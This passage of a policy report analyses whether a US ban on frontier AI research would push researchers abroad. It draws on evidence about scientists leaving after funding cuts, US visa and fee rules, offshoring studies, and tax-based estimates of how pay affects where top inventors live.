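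Azoulay and colleagues ran a better survey in the same month. They already had a list of 13,240 doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers for a study of how biomedical laboratories are managed, so they hadn't chosen the sample for its views on science policy. The 916 who replied rated how likely they were to stay in the United States and how likely they had been six months earlier. The share who were likely to stay had fallen by 21 percentage points. The response rate was only 8.3%, and the earlier rating relied on memory. According to the Association of American Universities (AAU), the largest falls were among trainees from Europe, followed by India and Latin America. Most of these trainees would have no particular reason to choose China.

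Applying for a job or grant abroad takes more effort than answering a survey. American scientists sent nearly a third more applications for foreign posts through Nature's jobs site in early 2025 than a year before. The blog Live in the Future reports that applications from the United States for the European Research Council's senior grants rose from 23 in 2024 to 114 in 2026. Most applicants for these grants fail, though. If one in ten of the 114 succeeded, Europe would gain about 11 senior scientists.

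### Completed moves by late 2026

In October 2026 the Associated Press reported that there was still "no way to quantify the overall change" nationally (Fortune's *‘I don’t think here is our home anymore’* (2026)). Data on particular groups of scientists are better.

The best figures cover new physicists. Each winter the American Institute of Physics asks people who finished a physics doctorate in the previous academic year where they now live. *More US Trained Physics PhDs are Leaving the US* (Mulvey, 2026) reports that 29% of the non-citizens who graduated in 2024–25 had already left the country, up from 16% a year earlier. Among US citizens, the share rose from about 5% to almost 12% over two years. If the earlier shares are a fair baseline, about 13 more people than expected left for every 100 non-citizens, and up to 7 more for every 100 citizens.

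The baseline is uncertain, though, because the non-citizens' rate has always varied from year to year. The institute also didn't ask anyone why they left. In *Physics PhDs Are Leaving the US at a Record-high Rate* (Zhang, 2026), the economist Dan Gross cautions that some earlier years came close to the 2025 rate and that another year or two of data is needed. Many of those who left will have taken temporary research posts and may return.

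Before the cuts, departure rates had long been steady. *A Quarter of US-Trained Scientists Eventually Leave* (Shvadron, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers people who earned science and engineering doctorates in the United States between 1980 and 2019 and kept publishing. About 10% left the country within five years and 25% within 15. The most recent graduates, tracked until 2024, lived through the whole China Initiative, and the overall rate didn't jump. That average could hide a rise among Chinese graduates, and only about a fifth of recent leavers went to China.

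In a survey that the news site STAT published in May 2026, 13% of 1,000 researchers with NIH funding said their laboratories had lost people to other countries (ITIF (2026)). This is a share of laboratories, so it overstates the share of people who left. The laboratories on Azoulay and colleagues' list averaged 5.4 students and postdoctoral researchers. At that size, if each affected laboratory had lost one of them, about 2.4% of students and postdoctoral researchers would have gone abroad, and if each had lost two, about 5%.

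Counts of moves to China are smaller. CNN found at least 85 scientists who had left the United States for full-time posts at Chinese institutions between the start of 2024 and late 2025, more than half of them in 2025 (Times Higher Education's *‘Very difficult moment’ prompts flight of US scientists to China* (2025)). The same article cites a Washington Post figure of about 850 departures since 2011. Kim's *Coming Home* gives a Princeton count of 50 tenure-track scholars in the first half of 2025. If these last two figures come from the same series, as seems likely, the rate rose from fewer than 60 a year before 2025 to about 100 a year, which would be a large proportional increase but a modest number of people. The 1,490 moves in the 2021 publication data show that the lists miss most junior scientists.

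Lists of departing scientists can also mix different causes. *America's Brain Drain*, an online database from Scientists Leaving USA, covers scientists who have gone mainly to Canada, Europe and China. It includes Gao Huajian, whose return to China CSET discussed in 2024, before the research funding cuts.

### From thinking about leaving to leaving

In both episodes, the share of scientists who considered leaving was many times the share who left in a year. Among scientists of Chinese descent, 61% had considered it, and perhaps 3% to 5% were leaving each year. As in the stem cell surveys, respondents could say they might leave without having to do so.

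The gap between stated intentions and actual departures is smaller when a survey asks how likely people are to stay, and when those people need a new job anyway. Azoulay and colleagues found that the share likely to stay fell by about 31 percentage points among non-citizens and 16 among citizens. In the physics data, actual departures rose by about 13 points among non-citizens and almost 7 among citizens, which in each group is about two fifths of the fall in the share likely to stay. The close match between the two groups' ratios is probably partly luck, since one survey covered biomedical trainees and the other covered physicists. But it suggests that new graduates act on such intentions fairly often.

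Departure rates among settled scientists may understate how many AI researchers would leave under a ban. New graduates have to look for work anyway and can take a job abroad as easily as one at home, while a professor with tenure, a laboratory and children at school can be just as unhappy and still stay for years. Frontier AI engineers mostly resemble the professor today, because they have good jobs they would have to give up. A ban would end those jobs and force them to look for new ones, which would put them closer to the graduates' position.

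### Which groups moved most

New graduates, especially those from abroad, left at the highest rates. Early-career scientists also had the least protection from the funding cuts, because they had no track record to help them win grants when less money was available.

Few senior scientists left, and those who did usually had an offer. Tobin Smith of the Association of American Universities (AAU) told the Associated Press that almost any vice-president for research could name "one or two top faculty" who had gone. The association has about 70 universities, so that would be about 70 to 140 people. Foreign governments were competing for them. Canada set aside more than $1 billion to attract researchers, and the European Union set aside hundreds of millions. The results so far look small relative to the budgets. One report in AAU's *Resources on American Researchers Leaving the United States* (2026)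 puts the number moving to France in the "dozens".

The senior scientists who go to China tend to be strong researchers. Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026) counted more than a dozen very prominent returns by September 2026. The Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions' *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* describes a study in which the number of elite-journal authors returning to China from all countries rose from 31 in 2004 to 1,409 in 2022. Among Chinese scientists in the United States, the likelihood of returning rose by about 3 percentage points more for the most cited half than for the rest, with nearly all of that difference coming from chemistry. By contrast, Shvadron and colleagues found that among doctoral graduates of all nationalities, those who stayed were slightly more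 productive and more cited in their first five years.

Returning scientists also improve the work of people around them. In the study of elite journals, scientists who wrote a paper with someone newly back in China scored about 15% higher on a citation-based measure of quality three years later. But the United States still gets some of the benefit of a departing scientist's work. Shvadron and colleagues looked at which countries' patents cite research by scientists who left. The American share was about 70% for work done before they left and 50% for work done afterwards, while their new country's share rose from 2% to 10%. The continued benefit to the United States depends on scientists publishing their findings, which frontier AI companies often don't do.

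## US visa limits and where the jobs went

Foreign graduates left at the highest rates after the funding cuts, and many of them could not have stayed indefinitely anyway. A foreigner who wants a career in American AI research needs a series of permits, most of which depend on having a job. A ban that closed a laboratory could therefore force some of its staff out of the country. Past visa limits also provide some of the best evidence on whether companies move work abroad when they can't hire the people they want at home.

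### How a foreign researcher gets permission to work

Many foreign AI researchers come to the US on an F-1 student visa to take a master's degree or a doctorate. After graduating, they can work in their field through Optional Practical Training (OPT). According to Newsroom America's *DHS Proposes $70,000 Fee for Foreign Student Work Program* (2026), OPT lasts up to 12 months at each level of education, and graduates in science, technology, engineering or mathematics can extend it by 24 months. An AI graduate therefore has about three years to get a longer-term visa.

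The usual next step is the H-1B, a visa for skilled workers. The employer applies for it, and it normally lasts three years, renewable for another three. Companies compete for 85,000 new places a year, 20,000 of which are reserved for people with advanced degrees from American universities. Because applications exceed places, the government holds a lottery. National Law Review reports that officials have finalised a rule weighting the draw by wage. Someone at the highest of four wage levels gets four entries and someone at the lowest gets one, which should help well-paid AI engineers. Universities and non-profit research institutes are exempt from the limit, so their recruits skip the lottery.

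The O-1 visa, for people of "extraordinary ability", has no cap and no lottery. Applicants need evidence such as prizes, influential papers or a high salary, so it suits established researchers better than new graduates. It also requires an American sponsor.

Permanent residents (green card holders) don't need an employer to stay in the US. Some accomplished researchers can apply for a green card without a sponsor, but because of annual limits by country of birth, people born in India or China often wait years for one, usually on an H-1B. Chinese-born researchers, who are the most likely to move to China, therefore tend to spend longer than most foreigners on visas that depend on a job.

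### The 2020 proclamation and the new fees

In May 2020 President Trump suspended the entry of Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy, under which civilian research serves the armed forces. Undergraduates were exempt. By September 2020 the State Department had revoked more than 1,000 visas. The suspension has no end date, and President Biden left it in place. In September 2026 the Carnegie Endowment still cited it as an example of the tighter rules that probably keep more Chinese AI researchers at home. Carnegie also attributed the change to there now being more jobs in China's AI industry. Comparing graduates of universities with and without military ties would help to show how much of the change is due to the rules and how much to the jobs.

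The better-known measure is Trump's September 2025 order, which set a $100,000 fee for new H-1B visas. Employers had previously paid about $2,000 to $5,000. The order generally did not apply to foreigners already in the country on student visas, or to standard renewals (Pavithran, 2026, *Trump extends $100,000 H-1B fee order*). It therefore spared most people who joined American AI companies after earning an American doctorate, and mainly affected those hired from abroad.

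In June 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts struck the fee down as a tax that Congress had never authorised. An appeals court refused in July to pause the ruling, as Raymond (2026) reported in *Appeals court rejects Trump bid to halt $100,000 H-1B visa fee ruling*. Another court had found the fee lawful, and that case was also on appeal, according to the law firm Littler. In September Trump extended the order for a year. By 1 October a second judge had blocked the fee, according to IANS's *Second US judge blocks $100,000 H-1B fee* (2026). The order still exists, but officials can't collect the fee while those rulings stand.

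The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which oversees immigration, has since proposed two fees that would affect AI graduates more directly. The first, from August 2026, is $103,265 for each new H-1B petition under the cap. McKenzie (2026), a science policy reporter at the American Institute of Physics, notes that universities would not pay it but companies hiring people with advanced American degrees would. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS issues proposed rule imposing $103k fee on cap-subject H-1B petitions* (2026) gives the department's revenue estimate, $8.8 billion a year. That is almost exactly 85,000 times the fee, so the department seems to assume that employers would still fill every place under the cap.

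The second proposal, DHS's *Optional Practical Training Fees* (2026), would charge $70,000 for a student's first period of OPT and $30,000 for any later one. Fees for a graduate who used all three years and then won the H-1B lottery would total more than $200,000. In *Comment on NPRM to Impose Fee on Optional Practical Training*, Shen (2026) argues on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that DHS has no power to set a fee unrelated to its costs. The Institute for Progress' *DHS's $100k Fee on STEM OPT Would Break High-Skilled Immigration* (2026) calls OPT the country's "most important pipeline for global talent". A frontier AI company could probably afford these fees, but many start-ups could not.

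Neither fee can take effect without a final rule. But DHS has finalised a rule that admits students until a fixed date instead of for as long as they study. Morgan Lewis' *New F-1 Rule Could Delay OPT Hiring and Interrupt Employment* (2026) warned that many graduates would need an extension of stay as well as a work permit. The rule was due to start on 15 September 2026, but opponents had challenged it in court by August, according to *United States* (2026), an alert from the immigration law firm Fragomen.

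If these measures stay in force, American companies will employ fewer foreign graduates when any ban begins. The ban would then displace fewer people, partly because some foreign graduates would already have gone home or never have come.

### Glennon's study of H-1B limits

The economist Britta Glennon's *How Do Restrictions on High-Skilled Immigration Affect Offshoring?* (2020) examines what American multinationals did when they couldn't get the H-1B workers they wanted. The annual visa cap fell suddenly from 195,000 to 65,000 in 2004, which greatly affected firms that relied on H-1B workers but had little effect on firms that hardly used them. Glennon linked visa records to data on the firms' foreign affiliates and used a difference-in-differences design to compare the two groups before and after the cut. The dependent firms increased employment at their foreign affiliates by 27% more than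 the others, according to NBER's *Restricting Visas for Skilled Workers Leads to Offshoring* (2020).

This comparison assumes that the two groups would otherwise have grown abroad at the same pace. They might not have, because many firms that relied on H-1B workers were in computing, and computing firms were already moving work to India in those years. Glennon therefore also used the visa lotteries of 2007 and 2008, when chance decided which petitions the government would consider. This test is more convincing because firms that lost the lottery should not differ much from firms that won in their other reasons for expanding abroad.

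Glennon estimates that the multinationals hired about 400 people abroad for every 1,000 visa refusals, and that the most globalised firms hired about 900. Those firms already had offices, managers and payrolls in other countries, which made it easier to hire there. Start-ups usually lack this option, and Glennon told the US Senate that they are more likely to fail when they can't hire immigrants.

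Glennon found that the growth was concentrated in China, India and Canada. India and China supply most H-1B workers, so a firm could often employ a refused applicant without asking them to move. Canada admits skilled workers more easily and is close to American headquarters.

Migration statistics count a graduate who loses the visa lottery and transfers from Seattle to Vancouver as a departure, but they miss the loss of an engineer in Bangalore who is refused a visa and joins the same company's Indian office, because that engineer never emigrated. Glennon's estimates cover both cases without separating them. They also count jobs of every kind at the affiliates, so they don't show how many were in research.

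Companies still respond this way. Pavithran reports that Alphabet, Google's parent company, has moved to expand its operations in India as firms adjust to the new visa rules.

An AI ban would give companies a stronger reason to move work abroad than a visa cap does, because a company under a cap can still do the project at home with other staff. Frontier AI companies also resemble the firms that responded most in Glennon's study. Google DeepMind, for instance, has its headquarters in London. But the visa cap left American companies free to hire abroad, whereas Congress could forbid them to do banned work through foreign affiliates. Glennon's result is therefore most relevant to a ban that covers only work done in the United States.

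### When an H-1B holder's project becomes illegal

Foreigners already in the country could also lose their right to stay if a ban ended their jobs. Since 2017, holders of H-1B, O-1 and several other work visas who lose their jobs have generally had a grace period of up to 60 days, or until their authorised stay expires if that is sooner. Fragomen notes that they can use it only once per approved petition and that officials may shorten or refuse it. Refusals were rare until 2026 but have become more common.

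In September 2026 DHS proposed abolishing the grace period. People who lost their jobs would have to leave immediately unless they had other permission to stay, and the government could start deportation proceedings against those who remained. The public could comment until 10 November, according to Manifest Law, and the change needs a final rule before it takes effect.

Suppose an engineer from China works in San Francisco on an H-1B, and a ban makes the engineer's project illegal on 1 March. The engineer's status depends on the job, not the project, so the ban doesn't itself end it. If the company switches the engineer to permitted work, such as making existing models cheaper to run, the engineer can stay, though the company may have to file an amended petition if the duties change substantially.

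If the company instead dismisses the engineer that day, it has to notify the government, and under the present rules the grace period ends on 30 April. By then the engineer needs a new employer to file a petition, or has to apply for another status, such as student or dependant of a spouse with a visa. The law firm Seyfarth lists these options, along with preparing to leave. The new employer would not have to enter the lottery, because the engineer already has a place under the cap. A pending application for permanent residence might also give the engineer a right to stay. Otherwise the engineer has to leave the US, and only China is certain to admit a Chinese citizen.

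A Chinese company that already recruits in the US might quickly offer a displaced engineer a job in Beijing, with no visa to arrange. ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, has offices in San Jose and Seattle, and its recruiters met researchers at the 2025 NeurIPS conference in San Diego, according to KrASIA.

Graduates on OPT can be unemployed for up to 90 days in total, or 150 if they have the science extension. Citizens and permanent residents can stay however long they are out of work.

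The breadth of the ban would largely determine how many visa holders found a new sponsor in time. Banks, drug companies and robotics firms want engineers who can train large models, so a ban limited to frontier training would leave these engineers many possible employers. But hundreds or thousands of people might be looking for jobs in the same two months, and some of their former employers would be shrinking.

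These departures would differ from the ones most people mean when they argue about a brain drain. The 2023 essay against a pause predicted that the least safety-conscious researchers would leave. Visa rules would instead force people out based on nationality and job status, including some who agreed with the ban and wanted to stay. Surveys about plans to leave would miss these people because they had no such plans.

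### Visa schemes in allied countries

People who have to leave the United States can move to another country that will admit them instead of going home. In July 2023, after a wave of layoffs at American technology companies, Canada offered H-1B holders a permit to work for any Canadian employer for up to three years. It limited the scheme to 10,000 applicants and reached the limit within two days. This shows how quickly an ally can attract applications from people whose position in the United States is insecure, but fewer than 10,000 may have moved, because applicants could keep the permit as insurance and stay in their American jobs. The scheme was open to H-1B holders in every occupation, so AI researchers were probably a small minority of applicants.

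Britain's Global Talent visa suits AI researchers better because it doesn't require a job offer. It admits a few thousand people a year across science, technology and the arts. The European Union's main scheme for skilled workers, the Blue Card, is much larger. Member states issued about 89,000 in 2023, more than three quarters of them in Germany. But applicants normally need a job offer, and the total covers every skilled profession. These figures show that Britain and EU members can process many skilled migrants, but they don't measure demand from AI researchers.

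If a ban displaced a few thousand people, these schemes could probably absorb most of them. Whether that helped the United States would depend on what research the host country allowed. Britain and France both have companies that build advanced models, and without bans of their own they would count as rivals in the sense used here. A researcher who moved from San Francisco to London could continue the banned work. The usual worry about China would be smaller, but the ban would still have moved the research abroad instead of stopping it.

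### Why few foreigners move to China

China has tried to attract foreigners too. Its K visa, which began in October 2025, is for young science and technology graduates and doesn't require an invitation from a Chinese employer. The evidence on take-up is indirect. IANS's *China struggles to lure foreign AI talent despite incentives* (2026) concludes from the Carnegie Endowment's data that special visas, research grants and other incentives have had limited success. But the data cover researchers who submitted papers to NeurIPS in May 2025, months before the K visa began, so they show how few foreigners earlier efforts had brought in but are weak evidence of this visa's effect.

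Just under 41% of the authors in that sample worked in China, and about 39% were Chinese-origin researchers working there. The small difference implies that only about 3% of the leading AI researchers in China took their first degree in another country, compared with about two thirds of those in the United States. That 3% probably includes Chinese citizens who went to college abroad and returned.

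Entry rules were probably never the main obstacle to foreigners working in China. Much of working life there requires Chinese, the state censors the internet, and few foreigners get permanent residence. The 2020 census found about 850,000 foreigners in mainland China, about 0.06% of the population, so a newcomer has few compatriots to join. Chinese employers also have many local graduates to hire. When the government announced the K visa, many people complained online that it would increase competition for jobs. Almost a fifth of young people looking for work at the time couldn't find it.

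A visa that doesn't require an employer is also of limited use to frontier AI researchers, because they need an employer with a large supply of chips. Chinese citizens, who are the people most likely to move from American laboratories to Chinese ones, don't need a visa. The K visa might matter more to Chinese-born researchers who have become American citizens, who would need permission to live in China because it does not recognise dual nationality.

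A US ban could make China more attractive to foreign researchers than it was when these figures were collected. They have so far been able to do frontier work in California, so they have had little professional reason to accept the disadvantages of moving to China. If a ban removed that option and other democracies followed, China might be one of the few places left to continue, and some foreigners would move there who would not have before. But so few move there now that even a tenfold rise would bring in fewer people than a modest rise in returns among the Chinese-origin researchers who work in the United States.

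### Visa changes made alongside a ban

Congress could include immigration provisions in the same law as a ban. The most useful would probably be a permit that let displaced staff stay for a year or two and work for any employer on permitted projects, much like Canada's 2023 permit. It would prevent forced departures, which are the easiest to prevent because these people want to stay. Unlike exit controls, it would not hold anyone against their will, but it would do little to keep researchers determined to continue frontier work.

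Faster permanent residence would have a more lasting effect. It would let Chinese-born researchers start companies and change jobs without worrying about a deadline. In an article republished by KrASIA, Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment said the US government should make it easier for Chinese nationals with doctorates to work in the country. He wasn't discussing a ban, but the case for his advice would be stronger if a ban put many of them out of work.

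If the US made entry easier for students, it could gain several times as many people as it lost, because the recent fall in Chinese students starting American doctorates, across all the sciences, is far larger than the number of leading AI researchers who move to China in an ordinary year. But new students lack the tacit knowledge of experienced engineers, and admitting them would not undo the transfer of knowledge by engineers who had already left. The main benefit would be to leave Chinese laboratories with fewer young researchers to hire. A ban would also make American universities less attractive to the students who most wanted to work on frontier AI.

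Visa changes could therefore keep many of the researchers who would otherwise be forced to leave, but if a few key people left, the changes would make up only for the number of researchers lost. American policy is moving in the opposite direction. If DHS abolished the grace period before a ban took effect, the engineer dismissed in San Francisco on 1 March would have to leave at once, with no time to look for permitted work.

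## How pay and taxes affect where top researchers live

An engineer who lost a frontier AI job to a ban might have to choose between a worse-paid job at home and a better-paid one abroad. Economists have a fair idea of how many highly paid people move for money, mostly from studies of taxes. Tax changes are useful to study because they change take-home pay by a known amount on a known date, without changing people's jobs. The studies find that foreigners respond much more to tax changes than a country's own citizens do.

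### What AI researchers earn

The best payroll data come from Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues (2026), in *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need*. They matched people who had published AI papers to US Census Bureau employment records and followed 42,000 of them between 2001 and 2021. In 2021, a researcher at the 99th percentile of pay in industry earned about $1.94 million, compared with $392,000 at the 99th percentile in universities. The gap of about $1.5 million was five times as large as in 2001. These figures are in 2015 dollars and leave out unexercised stock options and capital gains, so they probably understate what the best-paid people in industry made.

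Most AI researchers earn far less. Between 2011 and 2021, average earnings in industry were about $158,000 for men and $113,000 for women, in 2015 dollars. About 45% of the roughly 18,000 industry researchers in those years were born in the United States, 19% in China and 10% in India.

Pay at the very top has since risen much further. In 2025 Meta tried to staff a new superintelligence laboratory by hiring from its competitors. A WIRED report, summarised in OODA Loop's *Here’s What Mark Zuckerberg Is Offering Top AI Talent*, described packages of up to $300 million over four years and at least ten very large offers to OpenAI staff. Axios' *These AI experts are getting offered boatloads of cash by Zuckerberg* (2025) cites a New York Times figure of $250 million over four years for the researcher Matt Deitke. It also cites a Wall Street Journal report that Meta offered Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder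 of the start-up Thinking Machines Lab, as much as $1.5 billion over at least six years, a figure Meta disputes. Offers like these went to a small number of people, so they are weak evidence of what an ordinary engineer at a frontier laboratory earns.

Pay at Chinese laboratories is much less well documented, which is a serious gap because a researcher deciding whether to move would compare offers from both countries. The tax studies can show how people respond to a given difference in pay, but not how large the difference between California and Beijing would be after a ban.

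### How superstar inventors respond to tax rates

Economists measure how pay affects where people live with a mobility elasticity, which is the percentage change in the number of people living in a place when their take-home pay there rises by 1%. Suppose a country cuts its top tax rate from 60% to 50%. Top earners then keep 50 cents of each extra dollar instead of 40, a rise of 25%. About 25% more of them would live there if the elasticity were 1, but less than 1% more if it were 0.03.

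Inventors are probably the closest group to AI researchers for whom good estimates exist. *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva, 2016) uses patent records to follow inventors across countries. In the 2015 working-paper version, the main analysis covers 1977 to 2000 and eight countries: the United States, Canada, Japan, Britain, Germany, France, Italy and Switzerland. A patent lists its inventor's home address, so a move shows up when the same person later files from another country. The study ranks inventors by how often later patents cite theirs, and calls the top 1% superstars. Even among superstars, only about 4.6% changed country at least once, over an average of 12 years.

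A government that cuts taxes may also do other things that attract inventors, which would distort a simple comparison of high-tax and low-tax countries. The study therefore compares superstars with slightly less successful inventors in the same country and year. Both groups experience the same economy and research policy, but superstars are much more likely to earn enough to pay the top rate. If a tax cut attracts superstars more than the others, the tax is the likely reason. The model also accounts for distance, shared language and each inventor's technical field, and uses the quality of an inventor's patents to approximate what they could earn in each country.

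The elasticity was 0.02 or 0.03 for superstars living in their home country, depending on the comparison group, and between 0.63 and 1.04 for foreign superstars. The published article's preferred figures are about 0.03 and about 1. These are averages across the eight countries. In the United States, the elasticity for foreigners is similar, at 0.97, but for home nationals it is 0.003, a tenth of the average.

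A rougher check comes from 1986, when Congress cut the top US income tax rate from 50% to 28%. Annual growth in the number of foreign superstar inventors in the United States then rose from 6.8% to 16.4%. Among foreign inventors ranked between the top 10% and the top 25%, growth slowed slightly, from 12.7% to 11.3%. The implied elasticity for foreign superstars is about 3, well above the main estimate, though it comes from a single reform.

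Inventors who worked for multinationals were also more likely to take advantage of tax differences, while those whose company did much of its research in a country were less sensitive to the tax rate there. American frontier laboratories do much of their research in the United States, which probably helps to keep their staff there. A ban would remove that advantage for the research it covered.

### Denmark's tax scheme and moves between US states

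Denmark provides a cleaner test because its government sharply cut taxes for one group but not for a nearly identical one. Under a law passed in 1992, foreigners who started jobs in Denmark after 1 June 1991 paid a flat rate of about 30% for up to three years if they were researchers or earned enough to be in roughly the top 1% of workers there. Similar earners outside the scheme paid about 55% on average.

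Kleven, Landais and colleagues (2013), in *Migration and Wage Effects of Taxing Top Earners*, compared foreigners who earned just enough to qualify or more with foreigners who earned slightly too little. The two groups had grown in step throughout the 1980s. Within about five years of the reform, the number of qualifying foreigners had doubled relative to the others. Their take-home share had risen from about 45% to about 70%, so the elasticity is roughly:

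log(2) ÷ log(70 ÷ 45) ≈ 1.6

Danish citizens who had lived abroad for at least three years could also use the scheme, but hardly any returned because of it. Their estimated elasticity was 0.02, statistically indistinguishable from zero.

The Danish result for foreigners is probably too high for AI researchers in the United States. Denmark had only about 800 highly paid foreigners before the reform, so a fairly small number of arrivals could double the total. Kleven and colleagues expect smaller elasticities in countries that start with more foreigners. They also excluded people who qualified as researchers. Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva found a lower elasticity of 0.7 for inventors in Denmark, though their data included some who may not have qualified.

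How much people move in response to taxes depends heavily on their occupation. In a later review, *Taxation and Migration* (2020), Kleven, Landais and colleagues report that the number of qualifying foreigners in Danish sport and entertainment rose more than fivefold, while in all other industries it less than doubled. Footballers can do the same job in any country and have short careers. AI researchers probably fall between footballers and other professionals in how readily they move, because their skills are useful everywhere but they need an employer with a large supply of chips.

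Scientists move more readily within a country than between countries. In *The Effect of State Taxes on the Geographical Location of Top Earners*, Moretti and Wilson (2017) followed the most prolific 5% of American patent holders from 1977 to 2010. They compared the number moving between each pair of states with changes in the two states' taxes. When after-tax income in one state rose by 1% relative to another, the net flow of these scientists towards it eventually rose by 1.8%.

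The 1.8 is not directly comparable with the figures for inventors and for Denmark, because it describes the number of people who move each year, while they describe the number who live in a place. Only a small share of scientists move in any year, so each 1% rise in after-tax income increases the number living in a state by just 0.4% a year, although the gains accumulate. The estimates imply that New York gained about three star scientists a year when it cut its top income tax rate from 7.5% to 6.85% in 2006. Over ten years that would be about 30 people, or 2.6% of the state's star scientists. Moving between states doesn't require a visa or a new language, so after-tax income would probably have less effect on moves abroad.

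### If a ban halved researchers' pay

To see what these estimates would imply for a ban, suppose that it halves the best pay a researcher can get at home, and that pay abroad stays the same. If the elasticity is constant, the calculation is:

share still living in the country = (new pay ÷ old pay)^elasticity

With an elasticity of 0.03, the share of home nationals who stay is 0.5^0.03, or about 98%, so about 2% leave. The table also gives the American figures.

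| Group | Elasticity | Fall in number if pay halves |
|---|---|---|
| Home nationals, average of eight countries | 0.03 | 2% |
| Home nationals, United States | 0.003 | 0.2% |
| Foreigners, average of eight countries | 1 | 50% |
| Foreigners, United States | 0.97 | 49% |

Based on these figures, a pay cut would drive out almost no Americans and half of the foreigners, but neither result is reliable as it stands.

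One reason is that the elasticity depends on where people already live. This largely explains the difference between nationals and foreigners in the inventor study. The model gives both groups the same underlying sensitivity to pay, but the number of Americans living at home changes by only a tiny percentage because nearly all of them already live there. The elasticity of 0.003 therefore doesn't show that Americans care less about money, and the elasticity rises once people start to leave.

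The model's main coefficient, about 1.24, can be used to estimate the effect of a large pay cut directly. It implies that halving take-home pay in a country multiplies the odds of living there by 0.5^1.24, or about 0.42. For American superstars, the odds of living at home fall from about 410 to 1 to about 175 to 1, and the share abroad rises from 0.24% to 0.57%. About 0.3% leave, slightly more than in the table. If pay falls by 90%, the model's estimate is that about 4% leave, compared with 0.7% if the elasticity is constant. Both shares are small, but the model's is more than five times as large, and a 90% pay cut is realistic for some frontier researchers.

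A 50% cut is also larger than the changes the estimates are based on. The Danish scheme was one of the largest of these changes, and reversing it would cut take-home pay by about 36%. Most of the tax changes in the inventor study were much smaller.

The elasticity for foreigners reflects both people who leave and people who never come. A country can end up with half as many foreign researchers because fewer arrive over ten years, even if no more leave than usual. The Danish effect took about five years to build up. The table is therefore not a forecast that half of all foreign researchers would leave soon after a ban, at least if pay were the only thing that changed.

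It is also unclear which AI researchers count as foreigners. The patent records used in the main analysis don't give nationality, so the inventor study treats the country where someone first appears in the data as home. An engineer born in Chengdu who took a doctorate at Stanford and filed a first patent from California counts as American. Many Chinese-born researchers at American laboratories have a similar history. The study places them in the group that hardly responds to taxes, but they have a country to return to, which most American-born researchers don't. Their true elasticity is probably between the study's figures for domestic and foreign inventors, but the study can't show where.

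The main analysis also can't show how many researchers would go to China, which isn't one of the eight countries it covers. The most common moves in the data were between the United States and Britain or Canada. A British researcher who left California after a pay cut would most likely go home or to another ally. Forecasting moves to rival countries therefore requires combining these elasticities with evidence on where people go.

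### What pay leaves out

A tax rise reduces an inventor's take-home pay but doesn't change the laboratory, colleagues or project. A ban would take away the project as well. Being able to do the work legally elsewhere may be the strongest reason to leave, and the tax studies therefore leave it out. A model based only on pay would not have predicted that the stem cell scientist Roger Pedersen would give up half his salary to move to Cambridge.

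AI researchers don't always go where the pay is highest either. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues compared AI researchers who left universities for industry with those who moved from one university to another. Three years later, the first group earned about 63% more relative to the second. Yet in the early 2020s only about 3.4% of academic AI researchers moved to industry each year. Those who moved probably had better offers than those who stayed, so many who stayed may not have been able to get a 63% raise. But many of them could surely have earned more at a company, often without changing city. They may have valued tenure, teaching or the freedom to publish.

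Similarly, Moretti and Wilson found that star scientists who worked for companies responded to personal income taxes, while those at universities did not. Moretti and Wilson suggest that academics care more about colleagues and prestige. Stem cell scientists likewise ranked collaborators above state funding. Most of the people a frontier AI ban would affect work for companies and have at least shown that they are willing to take a corporate salary, so the low response of academics is a poor guide to how they would respond.

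Access to chips is another attraction. From 2017, the share of young AI academics moving to large, long-established companies each year rose from 2.6% to 3.8%, while the share moving to all other employers stayed at about 2.6%. That year, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which improves greatly with more data and computing power. Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues argue that large technology companies were best placed to exploit it because they already had both. Pay at the top was rising too, so these figures can't separate the appeal of chips from the appeal of money. If researchers follow computing power, a US ban would push them towards countries that had enough chips and still allowed large training runs.

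Family and language mostly discourage people from moving for lower taxes, which helps explain why low-tax countries don't fill up with highly paid foreigners. In a comparison of 25 European countries and the United States between 2009 and 2015, Kleven and colleagues found no sign that countries with lower top tax rates had more of them. Belgium taxed a top earner's last euro at about 75% and Bulgaria at about 25%, but foreigners with top-5% earnings made up 0.3% of Belgium's population and 0.01% of Bulgaria's. Taxes affect where people live, as the Danish reform shows, but other differences between countries matter more.

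Family, language and ambition can all be reasons for a Chinese-born researcher to leave the United States. A Financial Times writer argued in CNA's *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026) that more Chinese entrepreneurs now see greater opportunities at home than in Silicon Valley. People who want to found a company care about what its shares might one day be worth, which salary comparisons don't capture.

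Some researchers turn down even very large offers, at least for a while. One senior OpenAI researcher declined to become chief scientist of Meta's new laboratory, according to the WIRED report. *Big AI Lures Talent With Huge Pay* reports that Tulloch also refused Meta's offer at first, but joined a few months later. Both already had interesting and presumably well-paid work, so their refusals are weak evidence of what they would do if that work became illegal.

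### What researchers could still earn at home

How far pay would fall depends on what the ban allowed. If it covered only the training of the most capable models, engineers would still have plenty of permitted work. A broad ban on advanced AI research would eliminate many of those jobs.

The census averages of $113,000 to $158,000 in 2015 dollars, or roughly $160,000 to $220,000 in today's dollars, give a rough idea of pay in ordinary AI jobs. Actual pay may be higher because demand for AI skills has grown since 2021, although a sudden surplus of engineers would lower it. An engineer who earns $400,000 at a frontier laboratory might therefore lose about half of that, as in the worked example. A researcher who earns $2 million might lose 90%, and someone with one of Meta's largest packages would lose nearly all of their pay.

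The researchers who would lose the most pay wouldn't necessarily be the most likely to leave. The inventor study assumes that halving someone's pay has the same effect whether they earn $200,000 or $20 million. That may be reasonable for the inventors it covers. According to the study's sources, income at the 99th percentile of American inventors is about $1.6 million, close to the census figure for AI researchers. The assumption is less plausible for someone who has already been paid $100 million. They can afford to retire, start a charity or wait several years to see whether Congress repeals the ban, and would probably choose mainly based on what they want to work on.

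Researchers with less savings might feel more pressure to move abroad. Much of their pay can come as company shares, and a ban would probably reduce the value of those shares, even for staff who moved to permitted projects. The prospect of forfeiting shares by resigning now gives researchers a reason to stay with their employer, but it would matter less as the shares lost value. A government could offset part of the loss by subsidising permitted work, as Western countries did for Soviet nuclear scientists.

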